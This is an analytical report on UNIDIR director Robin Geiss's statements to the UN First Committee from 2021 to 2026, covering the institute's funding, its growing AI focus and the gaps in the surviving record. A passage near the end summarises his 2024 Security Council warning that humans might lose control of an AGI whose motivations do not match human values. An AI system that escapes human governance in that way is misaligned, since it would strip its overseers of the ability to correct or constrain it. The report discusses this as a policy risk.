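# Robin Geiss's statements to the UN First Committee on AI and emerging technologies

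## What are these statements, and which of them survive?

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and international security, and all UN member states sit on it. It meets in October and early November each year and works in three phases: a general debate, then thematic discussions on subjects such as nuclear weapons or outer space, then votes on draft resolutions that go on to the full Assembly. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025) lists 60 such drafts for that year, including separate texts on autonomous weapons, on AI in the military domain and on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons.

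The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the UN, based in Geneva. Its staff publish research, train diplomats, and advise governments and UN expert groups on weapons and arms control, but the institute does not negotiate. The members of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the UN Secretary-General, also serve as the institute's trustees and approve its programme of work and finances. The institute reports to the First Committee each autumn, normally through its director.

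Robin Geiss (also spelled Geiß), a German international lawyer, has been that director since 2021. He previously ran the Centre for International Law and Security at the University of Glasgow, and before that he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the UN press release *Secretary-General Appoints Robin Geiss of Germany*, he already had close to 20 years' experience in peace and security when he was appointed, with a focus on the impact of new technologies.

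A series of Geiss's statements cannot begin in 2020, because he was not yet director of UNIDIR. The United Nations' *Robin Geiss*, a profile from the time of his appointment, dates the announcement to 5 February 2021, and UNIDIR's biography, also titled *Robin Geiss*, dates his start to that April. His predecessor, Renata Dwan of Ireland, was still director in October 2020. She briefed the committee at the last of its three virtual meetings during the pandemic, according to the United Nations' press summary *Directors of Regional Centres Call for More Funding to Advance Disarmament Goals*. The United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2020), one of the committee's reports from that session, dates the meeting to 30 October. Geiss gave his first briefing a year later.

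### A ten-minute report on a panel

Geiss speaks in the thematic discussion on "disarmament machinery", the UN's term for the bodies that discuss, negotiate or study disarmament. The heads of those bodies open the discussion with a panel. The panelists are usually the president of the Conference on Disarmament (a 65-member negotiating forum in Geneva), the chair of the Disarmament Commission (where all member states deliberate), the chair of the Advisory Board and the director of UNIDIR.

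The format predates Geiss's tenure. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st meeting* (2019), a verbatim record, shows much the same arrangement on 31 October 2019, when John Borrie, a UNIDIR programme head, joined by video to present the report on Dwan's behalf.

The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record of 26 October 2023, gives the best picture of how the slot works. The meeting opened at 3 p.m. with four briefings, one of them a video, and Geiss spoke last. He said he had ten minutes, too little time to go into the details of the institute's research. At 3.50 p.m. the chair suspended the formal meeting so that delegations could question the panel, and it resumed at 4 p.m. The record omits the questions and answers, as it does every year, because the exchange is informal. No official text therefore shows whether a delegate pressed Geiss on AI, or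 whether he went further in reply than in his prepared remarks.

He used the slot to deliver a management report. He began with thanks and money, then covered staff, described the research programmes, counted publications and events, and closed with a list of key areas for the following year. He spoke to slides, but the record contains only his words, so some sentences refer to things a reader cannot see. For example, one slide showed the flags of the donor countries, and the record names only some of those donors.

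The speech is also easy to confuse with the longer annual report that UNIDIR's director formally submits to the General Assembly. The report that the United Nations (2024) circulated covers January to December 2023, and the trustees endorsed it on 25 June 2024. Geiss's October 2023 speech describes the same year while it was still under way, with publication figures up to September. The speech is less detailed, but it helps in tracing a change of emphasis because Geiss had to choose what to mention in ten minutes.

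Geiss shares the panel with presidents of the Conference on Disarmament, who tend to use it to explain another year without negotiations. The Conference has not fulfilled its negotiating mandate since the nuclear-test-ban treaty of 1996, as Norway's delegate complained in 2024. Geiss, by contrast, can report output. In 2023 he counted 89 publications by September, 105 events with more than 9,300 participants, and downloads from 190 countries.

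### The record, year by year

Two kinds of UN document cover these meetings, and verbatim records are much more useful than press summaries. A verbatim record is the official word-for-word text, with corrections allowed. A press summary is a paraphrase by the UN press office and carries a notice that it is not an official record. Geiss's 2023 speech runs to roughly 2,000 words in the verbatim record, while the press summary covers his 2021 briefing in about 160, so a topic missing from a press summary may well have been in the speech.

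The 2021 briefing was part of an online informal dialogue with eight speakers. *Statements from First Committee 2021* (2021), a listing by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, dates it to 21 October and notes one question from the floor, from Mexico. Informal meetings have no verbatim record. The United Nations' *Illicit Arms Trafficking, Mainstreaming Gender Perspectives, Reviving Stalled Disarmament Machinery* paraphrases Geiss's remarks, but his exact words are available only in UN Web TV's *3rd Informal Virtual Meeting of the First Committee*, a recording of the whole session that runs a little over 70 minutes.

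The committee's meeting on 27 October 2022 was again a formal one, with a four-person panel. The United Nations' *Disarmament Machinery Impasse ‘Cause and Consequence’ of Competing Strategic Priorities*, the press summary of that day, covers Geiss's statement in two paragraphs. Since this was a numbered meeting, the 25th of the 77th session, a verbatim record should exist under the symbol A/C.1/77/PV.25 and would be a better source than the summary. The full text of his 2023 speech is in A/C.1/78/PV.24, and the UN's digital library also catalogues the speech separately as Geiss (2023).

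Later statements are less well documented. For 2024, the United Nations' *‘Sad But True — No Region Spared from Crisis or Insecurity This Year’* places Geiss on the machinery panel but includes none of his remarks. It puts the briefing in the afternoon without giving a date, and adds that the debate would conclude on Tuesday, 29 October. The United Nations' *First Committee Speaker Says Gridlock in Disarmament Machinery* covers the end of the debate, at the 24th and 25th meetings. The briefing was therefore almost certainly on Monday, 28 October, and the numbering suggests it was at the 23rd meeting. No verbatim record of it has turned up.

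The panel did not speak in 2025. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 20th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated transcript of 28 October, records the vice-chair telling delegates that the machinery panellists due on 30 October had all sent their presentations in writing and that the Secretariat had circulated them. By 30 October the committee had already moved on to voting. The vice-chair did not name the panellists. Geiss had briefed the committee in each of the four previous years, so the circulated presentations very probably include one from him, but the transcript does not contain its text.

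The committee's provisional programme for 2026 scheduled the thematic discussions, including panels with senior officials, between 15 and 28 October. UNIDIR still listed Geiss as its director in September 2026, which makes a briefing by him likely, but no account of one has been found.

| Year | Date | Form | Best surviving source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21 October | Virtual, informal | UN Web TV recording; United Nations press summary |
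| 2022 | 27 October | In person | United Nations press summary |
| 2023 | 26 October | In person, with slides | United Nations verbatim record, A/C.1/78/PV.24 |
| 2024 | 28 October (inferred) | Oral briefing | United Nations press summary, with his name but none of his words |
| 2025 | Panel due 30 October | In writing | UN Transcripts, for the fact of the written presentations only |
| 2026 | Unknown; thematic discussions planned for 15–28 October | Unknown | None beyond the United Nations timetable |

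That leaves one complete official text, two paraphrases (one of them with a recording behind it) and three years without his words.

### Why so much of it is about money

About a quarter of the 2023 speech is about funding, and this part comes before any of the research, because UNIDIR has to keep raising most of its money. The UN's regular budget, which all member states must pay into, covers only a small fraction of the institute's costs. Nearly all the rest comes from voluntary contributions by governments and other donors.

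Geiss gave the committee funding figures in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022, more than 90 per cent of the institute's activities and almost all of its staff depended on voluntary contributions. He expected record revenue of close to $8 million and a record number of donors. But five or six European donors were supplying more than half of the total, and a falling euro was reducing the value of their contributions. The trustees told the same meeting that the institute needed to diversify its funding.

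A year later he reported contributions or commitments from 34 donors from every continent, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Income was on course to reach almost four times its 2018 level. The regular budget's grant to the institute had risen by about $400,000 in 2022, but voluntary contributions still made up more than 90 per cent of its funding. The regular budget paid for two of UNIDIR's 66 positions. Only 12 people held UN contracts, and most of the others worked as individual contractors through the UN Office for Project Services.

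In both years, Geiss raised the problem that UNIDIR's unearmarked funding was falling while its total funding rose. The institute can spend unearmarked money as it decides, whereas donors tie earmarked money to particular projects. An institute in that position can grow quickly and still have very little to spend on questions that no donor has chosen to fund. Geiss called the combination a considerable financial risk and told the committee that UNIDIR would seek its support for a larger regular-budget grant at the next opportunity.

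He also had smaller ways to encourage contributions. UNIDIR was working with the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that sets the institute's development-aid coefficient, in the hope of raising it from 27 per cent. The coefficient is the share of a contribution that a donor government may count as official aid. He also publicly thanked the 11 countries that had given or promised unearmarked money that year: Finland, Hungary, Iraq, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Türkiye.

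The request for more regular funding was still open in 2024. In June the trustees stressed its urgency, and on 17 October the United Nations (2024) issued a draft resolution by France and Germany on UNIDIR's activities and operations. The committee had this draft before it when Geiss joined the panel about eleven days later.

The audience for these speeches overlaps heavily with UNIDIR's funders, which affects how to read them. In 2023 Australia's delegate spoke shortly after the panel, praised UNIDIR's work, and mentioned that Australia had supported its conventional arms programme for the past two years. A director addressing that audience has every reason to show that the institute is busy and useful to all sides, and very little reason to criticise anyone. Geiss's 2023 statement is consistent with those incentives. He named no state except to thank it or credit its support, and he took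 no side in any negotiation. By contrast, the chair of the Disarmament Commission, speaking earlier on the same panel, called for a halt to the expansion of nuclear weapons.

The dependence probably affects the choice of subjects as well. Geiss told the committee that the research programmes were built to "dynamically reflect the disarmament priorities of a diverse international community". A topic may therefore move up his list because governments asked for it and paid for it. When AI gets more attention in these speeches, that is evidence about demand among states at least as much as about Geiss's own view of the danger.

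It would be going too far to treat the speeches as written to order, since nothing in the surviving statements shows a donor changing a finding. The institute's 34 donors include rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, so no single government has an obvious hold over it, although the European concentration of 2022 weakens that argument somewhat. The trustees were worried about donor influence before Geiss arrived. Their chair, Steffen Kongstad of Norway, warned the committee of the structural risk in 2019, saying that "near-total reliance on extrabudgetary funds challenges UNIDIR's autonomy and independence".

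## What did he say about AI and technology from 2021 to 2023?

Geiss mentioned AI in his first and third statements, and may well have done so in his second. He said little about it in the text that survives.

### 2021: one item in a list

Geiss had been director for six months when he addressed the online session of 21 October 2021. According to the United Nations press summary, he reported 38 publications and 62 online and hybrid activities with more than 6,000 participants. AI appears once, in a list of themes those activities had covered: nuclear-weapon-free zones, gender mainstreaming, arms control and "security concerns around artificial intelligence". He named conflict prevention, improvised explosive devices and security in outer space as themes for the future. The summary is a short paraphrase and contains nothing from him on cybersecurity or on autonomous weapons, which select and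 engage targets without further human action once activated.

Others were more specific that month. Selma Ashipala-Musavyi, who chaired the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, told the same session that no intergovernmental process dealt with the ways new technology might make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and she suggested a group of governmental experts. China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also raised AI and autonomy with the committee in 2021, Geiss's first year, in written statements included in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of submissions* (2021). China listed AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, among the military technologies affecting strategic stability, and called for studies and international rules. ASEAN wanted a legally binding instrument to counter threats from autonomous weapons, including the threat that armed groups might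 acquire them.

### 2022: a summary without AI

According to the United Nations press summary of 27 October 2022, Geiss listed five research programmes: conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, security and technology, gender and disarmament, and a new one on space security. He said that in 2023 the institute would emphasise nuclear dialogues, biological risks, new and converging technology, gender and inclusion, and conflict prevention. The summary of his remarks does not use the word "AI", but he probably meant to include it under converging technology, which refers to technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, that together create effects or risks that none has alone.

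Geiss had been working on AI. One week earlier, on 20 October, UNIDIR held a day-long conference on AI in New York, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2022* (2022). On 19 October, UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran a lunchtime side event called "Introduction to Responsible AI for Peace and Security". According to the conference report, *AI Disruption, Peace & Security* (Anand and He, 2023), Geiss opened the conference and moderated its closing panel, on how to build a culture of responsible AI.

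Geiss may have said nothing about AI to the First Committee seven days later, but only the verbatim record can confirm this. The press office numbered the meeting the 25th, which leads to the wrong document. In the official record, catalogued as the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 77th session* (2022), it is the 24th. The record is 27 pages long and has the symbol A/C.1/77/PV.24.

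### 2023: four mentions

In the United Nations verbatim record of Geiss's 2023 speech, AI takes up about 50 of roughly 2,000 words, spread over four places.

He first brought it up in an overview of current research. After nuclear and conventional weapons he came to AI, which he said UNIDIR was "investing in significantly and stepping up our focus on as demands increase". AI was the only area in that overview that he described as growing. He gave no budget, staff numbers or project titles, and AI had no research programme of its own. (It has since gained a permanent platform, which UNIDIR (2026) calls the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.)

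The second mention was of the Innovations Dialogue, which he said had focused on military AI that year. This is one of three flagship conferences that UNIDIR holds annually; the others cover space security and cyber stability. Anand and He trace the series to a 2018 General Assembly resolution on the role of science and technology in international security. UNIDIR held the first edition in 2019. The series aims to have diplomats, engineers, companies, academics and civil society groups examine a technology together, and to clear up myths about it. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026) was about electromagnetic disruption, but AI was the subject in both 2022 and 2023, so the conference Geiss mentioned continued an existing line of work.

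Third, he named an "artificial intelligence policy portal" in a list of digital tools, without explaining it. The list also included UNIDIR's older cyber policy portal, a space security portal, a lexicon for outer space security and a database on how countries implement the Biological Weapons Convention. Judging by its name and the other tools, the AI portal is an online reference on AI policies. Geiss said the institute was building such tools because it wanted its research to reach as wide an audience as possible, and "publications alone do not cut it".

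The last mention came in the key areas for 2024, where he called "responsible AI in the military domain" a big issue for the institute, alongside biological risks. The term covers much more than weapons. Anand and He describe responsible AI as an approach to the whole life of a system, from research and design through use and maintenance. A government or company starts by adopting broad principles, then has to turn them into testing standards, risk assessments, accountability checks and guidance for staff. Anand and He add that the approach builds trust, which makes rapid adoption easier. Responsible AI is therefore a way to govern how armed forces use AI, on the assumption that they will use it. States that would reject a ban can still support this, which probably helps explain why the phrase suits a UN institute.

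Geiss mentioned space security more often than AI in the speech. He referred to a research programme, a conference, a portal and the lexicon on space security, and included it among the current research areas and on the list for 2024. For cybersecurity, he mentioned a research area, a conference and a portal.

### What he left out

Geiss did not name autonomous weapons in 2023. He did list drones among the research areas, without mentioning autonomy, and he referred to UNIDIR's work with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons. He also did not describe how military AI might cause harm, and he proposed no rule for it.

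UNIDIR had more to say about AI risk than Geiss, its director, told the committee. Anand and He's summary of the 2022 conference includes the risk that faster military decisions lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. It also describes the AI systems of the time as brittle and easy for an adversary to fool, so they might be less accurate than human operators on a complex battlefield. Military uses were still rudimentary, and the most prominent were in intelligence and surveillance, cyber defence, influence operations and combat simulation. These points summarise what 26 speakers discussed and should not be attributed to Geiss just because he opened the event.

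Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, chair of the Disarmament Commission, was more specific than Geiss on the 2023 panel. He spoke of AI's "potential for abuse or harm", singled out nuclear arsenals and satellites as places where responsible development mattered, and suggested that the Commission could take these up in future. Margit Szűcs of Hungary, president of the Conference on Disarmament, reported that the Conference had held substantial discussions on military AI that year.

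Geiss's omission of autonomous weapons is more noticeable because of when he spoke. Two days earlier, the committee had spent a whole day on science and technology. The United Nations' press summary of that debate, *Without Adequate Guardrails, Artificial Intelligence Threatens Global Security*, reports speakers' warnings that time was fast running out to limit autonomous weapons and military AI. Six days after his speech, the committee adopted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority, with a few votes against, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others. The omission is consistent with the rest of Geiss's speech, in which he took no side in any negotiation.

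### A change of view, or more demand?

Set side by side, the two lists of priorities show AI moving from an implied topic to a named one.

| Subject | For 2023 (press summary, 2022) | For 2024 (verbatim record, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Advancing nuclear dialogues | Nuclear risk |
| Biology | Biological risks | Biological risks |
| Technology | New and converging technology | Converging technologies; responsible AI in the military domain |
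| Gender | Gender and inclusion | Gender and nuclear policies; conflict-related sexual violence |
| Conflict | Conflict prevention | Not listed, though named among current research areas |
| Space | Not listed | Support for space security policymaking |
| Conventional arms | Not listed | Weapons and ammunition management; craft-produced and improvised weapons |
| Other | Not listed | Micro-disarmament; links with climate and youth |

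The comparison is uneven because only the second list comes from Geiss's own words, and he said even that list was not comprehensive. The first list omits space security, although UNIDIR had just set up a programme on it, which suggests how much a short list can leave out. The difference between the two documents may therefore partly explain why AI appears to be a new topic in the second.

If the shift is real, there is very little evidence that it happened because Geiss came to see AI as more important between the two speeches. AI was already in the 2021 summary, he had specialised in new technologies before joining UNIDIR, and he chaired a panel on responsible AI a week before the 2022 statement. He also gives no opinion in the 2023 text on how dangerous AI is.

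The other explanation is demand, and it is the one he gave himself. He didn't specify whose demands were increasing, but he was speaking to governments, and the diplomatic calendar supports him:

- In October 2022, 70 states joined in a statement to the First Committee on autonomous weapons.
- In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague.
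- In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI.
- In September 2023 one of the speeches at the General Assembly, in extracts published by Reaching Critical Will, called for new governance frameworks for threats "from artificial intelligence to lethal autonomous weapons systems".
- For December 2023 the UN and the Republic of Korea had planned a conference in Geneva on governing military AI, as a UN regional director told the committee in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 23rd meeting* (2023).

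The Netherlands was promoting responsible military AI as a diplomatic cause while helping to fund UNIDIR's work on it. Anand and He list the country among the funders of UNIDIR's security and technology programme, with Czechia, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Microsoft. Space security seems to have followed a similar path. The General Assembly created a working group on space threats in December 2021, and by October 2022 UNIDIR had a new space programme.

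Demand is the better explanation, with two reservations. First, Geiss also used "growing demand" as his general argument for a bigger budget, and he applied it to the whole institute before he applied it to AI. Second, UNIDIR helped create the interest it was responding to. Nearly 1,700 people attended the 2022 conference in person or online, and a side event introducing responsible AI during the First Committee's session could well prompt delegations to ask for more.

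States' comments about UNIDIR in these debates were general, though one might expect them to have mentioned AI research if they wanted it from the institute in particular. In 2022, according to the United Nations press summary, the Republic of Korea praised UNIDIR's research on cybersecurity, space, and chemical and biological threats, but did not mention its work on AI. Bangladesh asked for more predictable resources for the institute, and Egypt asked for it to have more financial independence, as it did again in 2023. The Netherlands, despite its interest in military AI, used its 2023 statement in the machinery debate to credit UNIDIR with a long list of proposals for reforming the Conference on Disarmament.

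Australia came closest in 2023, when its delegate said that new technology was having a "profound and cross-cutting impact" on the committee's work and that the disarmament machinery had to keep pace. Australia also supported new mechanisms to monitor scientific and technical developments relevant to arms control. The delegate then praised UNIDIR in general terms, without mentioning AI.

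## What has he said since 2024, and how does it compare with his speeches elsewhere?

No text or summary of Geiss's statements to the First Committee in 2024, 2025 and 2026 has surfaced, so what he said there about AI is unknown. However, a fairly detailed account exists of what he told the UN Security Council on 21 October 2024, about a week before his First Committee briefing that year. He warned the Council that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. His surviving statements to the committee contain no similar warning.

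The most likely reason is that the occasions differed. The First Committee hears an annual report from an institute that many of its members fund, whereas the Council was holding a special briefing on science and security. The late October 2024 statement would best test this explanation, but it is among the missing ones.

### The missing statements

In 2024 Geiss shared the panel with Muhammad Usman Iqbal Jadoon, chair of the Disarmament Commission, Daniel Meron, president of the Conference on Disarmament, and Shorna-Kay Richards, chair of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The United Nations press summary includes no remarks from any of the four, so it is not evidence that Geiss had little to say.

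At least two of the bodies on that panel were working on technology at the time. According to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Disarmament Commission had begun a new three-year cycle in April 2024 with a working group on emerging technologies. The Advisory Board was halfway through a two-year exercise on the risks and opportunities of scientific advances, and one of its main concerns was ensuring human control over AI and autonomous weapons. The board also serves as UNIDIR's trustees, so Geiss's overseers were discussing human control of AI that same year. It would be surprising if he had left AI out of his briefing, but how much he said about it is unknown.

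In 2025 the panel submitted its presentations in writing, and no text from Geiss has turned up. He was not on the panel that the committee heard on 21 October 2025 either. In an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 11th plenary meeting* (2025), the chair introduces three panellists: Adedeji Ebo, deputy to the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; Sergio França Danese, representing the agency that oversees Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone; and Ana María Cetto, who chairs a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The United Nations report on the session does not list Geiss among the speakers.

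There is even less evidence for 2026. On 9 October 2026, during the general debate, UNIDIR (2024) revised its web page about its events around the committee. The revision shows that the institute was active during the session, but not what, if anything, its director told delegates.

### AI moves up the committee's agenda

The committee did much more about AI in these years than in 2023. In 2024 the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain, one of five new proposals that the committee adopted that session. The General Assembly passed it on 24 December as resolution 79/239. The Netherlands' 2025 statement, *UNGA 1C80*, describes support for the resolution as overwhelming.

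The Secretary-General then produced a first report on the subject, which drew 32 submissions from states and several more after the deadline. Ebo gave that figure to the committee in October 2025 and said that most reports on recurring subjects had drawn fewer than ten replies. He took this to mean that states value reports on new issues. The figure is also some of the better evidence for the demand Geiss had spoken of in 2023, because it is a count of governments that made submissions.

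The same two countries brought a follow-up resolution in 2025. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, and the Netherlands told the committee that 63 states had already co-sponsored it, according to UN Transcripts. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 5 December 2025. The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices.

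A separate resolution covers autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it went further. In its draft, the committee called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". It also acknowledged the resolution on military AI and asked that the two discussions complement each other. Diplomats were working towards possible rules for one class of weapon while exchanging views on military AI as a whole. The phrase Geiss used in 2023, "responsible AI in the military domain", belongs to the broader and less contentious discussion.

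UNIDIR also expanded its own programme, announcing a series of side events, apparently for the 2025 session, that would put AI "at the centre of discussions". One was on AI proliferation. In arms control, proliferation usually means the spread of weapons, or of the materials and knowledge to make them, to more states and armed groups. Controls work best when there is something scarce to monitor, such as enriched uranium, but AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, and a trained model is a file that people can copy. UNIDIR therefore planned to ask what proliferation means for AI and how to evaluate the risk, with technical examples.

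The institute's formal account of that year is UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), which its trustees endorsed in June 2026. The AI work it lists includes:

- a first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, with more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online, the institute's best-attended event to date
- a fellowship for women in AI, which drew more than 250 applications from 90 states
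- consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East ahead of the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, where UNIDIR proposed a framework for how companies should behave
- research on how quantum technology and AI interact, and a "Watchtower" project meant to give early warning of technologies with security implications.

UNIDIR also made the governance of emerging technologies one of three core areas in its strategy for 2026–2030. None of this shows what Geiss said in his 2025 presentation. He probably mentioned an AI conference of that size, but that is a guess, and a one-sentence mention would not be a statement on AI.

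States rarely connected UNIDIR with technology in the machinery debates, much as in 2022 and 2023. According to the United Nations press summary, the Netherlands warned on 29 October 2024 that AI and autonomous weapons, as they converged with existing technologies, were shaping new arms races. The summary does not mention UNIDIR.

A year later, Belize was among the first speakers in the debate. Speaking for the Caribbean Community, it welcomed the Disarmament Commission's work on emerging technologies and called for collective action to keep AI and autonomous systems from becoming a source of instability. South Africa, speaking for 86 states, cited the institute's research on the shortage of women in disarmament forums, especially in leadership roles. The automatic transcript from UN Transcripts renders the institute's name as "UNITY".

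### The Security Council briefing

Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired the Security Council's meeting of 21 October 2024 on anticipating how scientific developments will affect peace and security. The account of Geiss's briefing comes from a summary with several quotations, published the next day by UNIDIR (2024). The institute chose what to include and had an interest in making its director sound important, so the Council's verbatim record would be a better source.

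According to UNIDIR, Geiss first argued that technologies are developing and spreading faster, which leaves policymakers less time to react. Militaries and governments now treat cyber tools and advanced robotics, once "emerging" technologies, as a normal part of security, and newer technologies are going through the same stages more quickly. As an example, he said that the electric grid took half a century to reach 100 million homes, while ChatGPT reached the same number in two months. The comparison is loose, because a power company has to run a cable to every house, whereas anyone with a browser can try a chatbot. But it still supports his point that millions of people may be using a technology before a government has formed a view on it.

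He then turned to convergence, or the way technologies combine, which he had also listed for the First Committee in 2023. He told the Council that convergence and the dual-use nature of these technologies (their civilian and military applications) can have unintended consequences in war and humanitarian crises. An expert who watches only one field may miss an effect that arises from combining two, so he called for a systematic way of looking ahead, particularly in AI, biotechnology and space exploration.

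The Pact for the Future, which UN members had adopted the month before, stresses the use of evidence in policymaking. Geiss said this was especially relevant to science and technology, "where media hype often surpasses solid scientific understanding".

He then singled out two technologies. He said quantum technology could disrupt global security in as little as five to ten years, or between 2029 and 2034. The clearest danger is to encryption. Much of the encryption in use in 2024 relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. He also expected large changes in surveillance and warfare, though UNIDIR's summary does not explain how they would happen.

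Geiss also spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought could be a force for good in dealing with global problems. But he worried that once AGI surpassed human intelligence, people "might lose the ability to govern or constrain its actions", and that it is difficult to make sure an AGI's motivations match human values. Each problem makes the other worse, because people could correct a badly motivated system if they still controlled it, and would have less to fear from losing control of a system whose motivations matched their values.

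Both of Geiss's worries about AGI could come true even if everyone involved had good intentions. He was describing what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem. UNIDIR's summary introduces this passage by saying that the misuse of AGI poses existential risks, which is a poor description because misuse requires someone who intends harm. At least in the summary, Geiss gave a date for quantum technology but none for AGI, and he put no probability on losing control of AGI. He asked policymakers to take the risk seriously.

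His proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted the Council to hold regular "horizon-scanning dialogues" and to consider an annual briefing on how scientific developments affect peace and security. UNIDIR's Futures Lab, which studies possible futures, would provide expert advice. The discussions would help the Council spot new needs for protection early and work out how existing international rules apply to new technologies. He also spoke in general terms of global governance frameworks that can keep pace. The summary does not mention a treaty, limits on developing AGI, or inspections.

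A yearly briefing is too slow for a world in which, by his own example, a product can reach 100 million users in two months, and it is a small response to a danger that UNIDIR calls existential. In his defence, the Council had never regularly discussed such things, and a research institute has no authority to propose binding rules to it. A first step that requires almost nothing of Council members is also more likely to happen. The proposal would also have given UNIDIR a standing role.

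### Why the two speeches differ

In October 2023, according to the United Nations verbatim record, Geiss spoke about AI as a subject of UNIDIR's research and about armed forces using it responsibly. A year later, he spoke to the Council about AI itself getting out of control. Autonomous weapons do not appear in the 2023 speech or in UNIDIR's summary of the 2024 one.

If the occasion explains the difference, his other reports to member states should also leave out AGI, even when they are long. The report on 2025 fits this prediction. It runs to 24 pages, and UNIDIR issued it well after he had warned the Council. Its section on security and technology calls the need for forward-looking governance urgent, but does not mention AGI, loss of human control or autonomous weapons. It is mostly about conferences, consultations and online tools. The ten-minute limit on his speeches is therefore unlikely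 to be the main reason he avoided such subjects in the committee. The report is weaker evidence than a speech would be, because it is a formal institutional document endorsed by trustees and so less personal.

The format doesn't rule out warnings, though. In October 2025 Deepayan Basu Ray, who runs the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, gave the committee much the same kind of annual report. Before describing his centre's activities, he told delegates in one sentence that AI, autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities were transforming the region's strategic environment. The chair of the Disarmament Commission also talked about the harm AI might do when he sat beside Geiss in 2023. Geiss could have done the same, so his restraint was partly a choice.

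Fear of offending donors explains little of the difference. Switzerland, which chaired the October 2024 meeting, and the Security Council's five permanent members all fund UNIDIR, so he was speaking to donors both times. A UN official can also warn about AGI without accusing any government, which makes it safer than commenting on a particular country's drones.

Timing is a more serious alternative explanation. The two speeches are a year apart, and Geiss may have become more worried about advanced AI in between, or more willing to talk about it. Governments were also paying more attention to AI by the end of 2024. One full speech to the committee and one summary of a speech to the Council are too little evidence to separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the date.

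The missing First Committee statement from 2024 would nearly settle whether Geiss's 2023 speech was mild because of the occasion or because it came earlier, since he gave the 2024 statement only about a week after the Council briefing. If he again spent his time on publications, events and funding, the occasion is almost certainly the explanation. If he repeated the warning about losing control of AGI, the 2023 speech was probably mild because it came earlier. An invited speech from 2022 or 2023 that discussed the long-term future of AI at length but left out loss of control would also suggest that he came to the worry later. The written presentation from 2025 would be a weaker test because another year had passed, but a warning about AGI there would still show that he did not consider the subject out of place in a report to the committee.
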